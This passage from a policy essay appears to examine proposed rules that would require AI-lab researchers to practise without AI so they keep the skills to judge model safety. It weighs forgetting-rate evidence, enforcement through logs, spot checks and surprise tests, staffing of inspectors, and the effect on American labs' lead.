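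None of this is good evidence for a particular quota, because the forgetting rates are weakly supported. Park and colleagues estimated them from studies of pilots, students, drivers and doctors, but based each estimate on a single measured decline. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill. For doctors, they used the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study, which a heavier workload may have caused. The estimates also use different units of time, and a step in the simulation has no fixed length in days.

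The paper's most thorough estimate uses the maths scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for work handed to technology. It gives a learning rate of 0.013 and a forgetting rate of 0.004. These rates lower the share of practice below which skill collapses from 37.5% to about 24%, but uncertainty in the learning rate alone means the share could be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The scores also fell for many other reasons, and schoolchildren are not much like alignment researchers.

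Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the model's sharp thresholds or irreversible losses. The simulation is more useful as a warning that a small practice quota might achieve almost nothing than as a guide to how large the quota should be.

Whatever minimum amount of practice a regulator set, many labs would probably do exactly that much. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that divides a task between people and AI at the lowest cost, including a charge for the risks of each. If every person costs more than some available AI, a firm required to give people a minimum share of the work gives them only that share.

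Suppose a piece of work costs a firm $500 when a person does it and $50 when an AI does, including the cost of risk. If a rule requires people to do 10% of such work, the average cost is $95 per piece. Each further percentage point adds $4.50, so the firm stops at 10%. It would also stop there if the AI were only a dollar cheaper.

The model leaves out the future value of a practised person, so a lab that cared about fallback skill might do more than the quota requires. Some labs would also do a little extra to avoid breaking the rule by accident. But many researchers may dislike unaided work, as METR's developers did, and a lab under pressure is unlikely to push them past the minimum. A regulator should therefore set the quota at the amount it wants people to do, rather than set it low and hope that good labs exceed it. The same pressure would lead labs to choose whatever qualifying work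 slows research least, which is why the draft rule specifies a full project.

A regulator could learn how much practice works by varying the amount. Under the draft rule, 25 randomly chosen team members could practise for half a day a week and the other 25 for a full day, at an extra cost of $2.5 million a year in pay. The regulator would then compare the two groups' results on the outside tests. It could detect only a large difference from one team of 50, but could detect a smaller one by pooling results from the five biggest labs. If the two groups did equally well, the regulator would have no reason to require the full day.

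### What tool logs can and cannot show

Labs already record much of what their staff do with AI. A log of requests to a lab's models would show whether a researcher had used an agent during practice hours. Checking the log would take almost no effort and would catch people who forgot, but it would miss anyone who used a phone or a model running on their own laptop.

An inspector might instead look for traces of AI in the work itself. Yao tried something similar with data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision. Yao combined three possible signs of AI use into a score: solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts at each problem and doing less rapid debugging. Yao then compared this score with how the programmers' skill developed.

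The same pattern was linked to different outcomes in different groups. Among users who had not reached two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed the pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly, with a shortfall of about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the contests, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Among recent entrants to one of the contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that scored higher without AI.

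That last result is only suggestive, since a link that strong would arise by chance about one time in 18. Yao also could not see who used AI, and people who qualify for elite contests differ from others in many ways. Yao proposes that some programmers let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that the contests' qualifying rounds exclude most of the first group. If so, a lab that punished researchers for AI-like work would penalise some of its best learners. A supervised test would distinguish the two groups more reliably.

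### Rooms without AI

A lab could set aside a room for tests, and perhaps for some practice, with computers that aren't connected to the internet or to the lab's agents. Researchers would leave their phones outside. The computers would need copies of documentation and enough chips to run small experiments.

Much of an AI lab's research is about AI models, so a researcher, unlike someone sitting an exam, may need to run a capable model and could ask it for help. The lab could use a model too weak to help much. If the experiment needs a strong one, researchers could submit a fixed list of prompts in advance, and an inspector could read the log afterwards.

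Unfamiliar code could be another obstacle. If agents wrote a lab's research software and nobody has worked in it by hand for a year, a researcher taking the test may spend the whole day trying to start an experiment. That would be worth knowing, since the same thing would happen in an emergency, but it would be a poor test of scientific judgement. The outside body should probably test judgement and the ability to work in the code separately.

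### Spot checks and surprise tests

Some researchers will use AI if nobody is watching, as people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies did. Nobody seems to have measured how often lab staff would do this. They have more at stake, but they also have deadlines.

Random checks would catch most regular offenders. Under the draft rule, each researcher does the equivalent of 52 half-day sessions a year. If inspectors visited 5% of sessions and always recognised AI use, they would have a 93% chance of catching, within a year, a researcher who used AI in every session. If they recognised it only half the time, the chance would be 73%. Inspectors who always recognised AI use would have only a 23% chance of catching someone who used it in just five sessions, but that person would still be getting most of the practice.

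A lab can also reduce the temptation to use AI during practice. A researcher whose colleagues are waiting for the result of a practice project has a strong reason to ask an agent to finish it, so managers could agree not to set deadlines for these projects. Researchers who admitted to using AI could repeat the session rather than be punished, since punishment would make them hide it.

Surprise tests directly check whether researchers have kept their skills. With ten people tested each quarter, any one member of the team would have a 59% chance of being picked at least once a year, so nobody could safely let their skills lapse. The results would also help show whether the team's overall skill is declining. Suppose the outside body investigates whenever fewer than six of the ten pass. If everyone has an 80% chance of passing, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If that chance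 falls to 50%, it will detect the decline in the first quarter 62% of the time, and within two quarters 86% of the time.

Those figures depend on every test being equally hard, which would be difficult to ensure with new problems each time. The outside body could give some of the problems to a comparison group, such as former lab researchers, to see whether low scores in a quarter reflected weaker researchers or a harder test.

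### Inspectors and secrecy

Government evaluators inside labs, as in the SAFE AI Act, could run the tests and spot checks alongside their other work. Labs could also ask the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit to do this. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could also check practice records, although a lab can replace an auditor it hires.

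The rule would not need many inspectors. If the five biggest labs each had a team of 50 under the draft rule, inspectors would give 200 tests and make 650 spot checks a year. Suppose each test takes two days to run and mark, each check takes an hour, and the inspectors write 40 new problems a year at two weeks each. This work would take about 880 working days a year, or four full-time people. It would be harder to find four people with the right skills who don't want to work for a lab than to pay their salaries.

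A practice rule could be ineffective if there are too few inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The requirement would then be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to evaluate models on time. A practice rule could have the same flaw if overdue tests counted as passes, but counting them as fails would penalise labs for the government's delays. A compromise would be to let people whose tests are overdue keep their approval rights for one extra quarter, and to publish the number of overdue tests.

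Labs will worry that a practice project might reveal an unreleased method to an inspector who could later join a rival. Inspectors could read the work on the lab's premises and take away only a record of the hours and results. The public would see totals for a full year, because one quarter's results for ten people might reveal who had failed. But secrecy can also protect a lab from embarrassment, as when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The inspectors, not the lab, should therefore decide whether a result is too sensitive to publish, and the lab should have a right of appeal.

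### Whether the rule would protect the wrong skill

A rule could require researchers to practise a skill, such as writing training code by hand, that is no longer useful by the time the rule applies. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. In that period, the AI time horizon that METR measures would double five times if it kept growing at its recent rate.

Legislators could write the rule's purpose into law and leave the choice of tasks to a body that revises them every year. The purpose might be to ensure that people can judge evidence about a model's safety without relying on that model. One year's test might involve debugging an evaluation, and the next year's might involve finding the flaw in a long AI-written argument. The body would still have to guess which abilities will matter, and it could guess wrong.

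Opponents could also say that people learn what they need by working with AI, and there is some evidence for this. Yao cites a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Yao also cites a study in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers AI for three months and then a task without it. The senior lawyers did better than lawyers who had not had AI. The junior lawyers did no better on average, though more of them did either very well or very badly.

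Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who had practised with ordinary ChatGPT scored 17% lower on a maths exam taken without it than pupils who had never had access, while pupils whose version gave only hints did no worse. People can evidently learn with AI if they keep doing the thinking. A quota of practice hours would make such people practise needlessly, whereas a pass mark would let them qualify however they acquired the skill. If researchers who never practised passed the outside tests as often as those who did, the regulator could drop the required hours and keep the tests.

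A related argument is that people should put the time AI saves them into skills that AI doesn't have yet. Park and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated people a second skill. When these people spent all the time they saved on the second skill, their average skill ended slightly higher than before. They lost both skills when AI could do both. The result follows from the model's assumptions, but it shows that the argument depends on how long AI takes to acquire the new skill. For most research skills, that now looks like a short time. Judging whether to trust the AI is different, because people may want to keep doing that even after AI can do it better.

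### Whether labs abroad would gain

A practice rule in the United States would slow American labs but not labs elsewhere. Prabhakar and colleagues report that independent assessments in mid-2026 put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. If every researcher at the American labs practised for half a day a week and this set the labs back 11 days a year, a three-month lead would last about eight years, with everything else unchanged. If it set them back 36 days a year, the lead would last two and a half years. A rule that covered only the people who judge safety could slow research much less, as long as their practice did not delay everyone else.

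The lead could shrink faster than this if small delays compound. Other policies, such as export controls on chips, probably matter more. But the objection has some force against a quota that covers a whole lab, especially if regulators raised it to 30% or 40%, the levels at which Park and colleagues' simulated people kept most or nearly most of their skill. At *a* = 0.3, a lab would lose 52 days a year under a 40% quota.

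Labs might also move their research teams to a country without the rule. To prevent this, a government could apply the rule to any company that sells a frontier model within its borders, wherever its researchers work. The rule would then formally cover foreign labs, but American officials could hardly inspect an office in Beijing unannounced, and people could still download Chinese models with public weights. A foreign lab could agree to supervised tests in exchange for access to American customers, and it would then lose as much research time to the rule as its American rivals do. But labs with few American customers would have little reason to agree.
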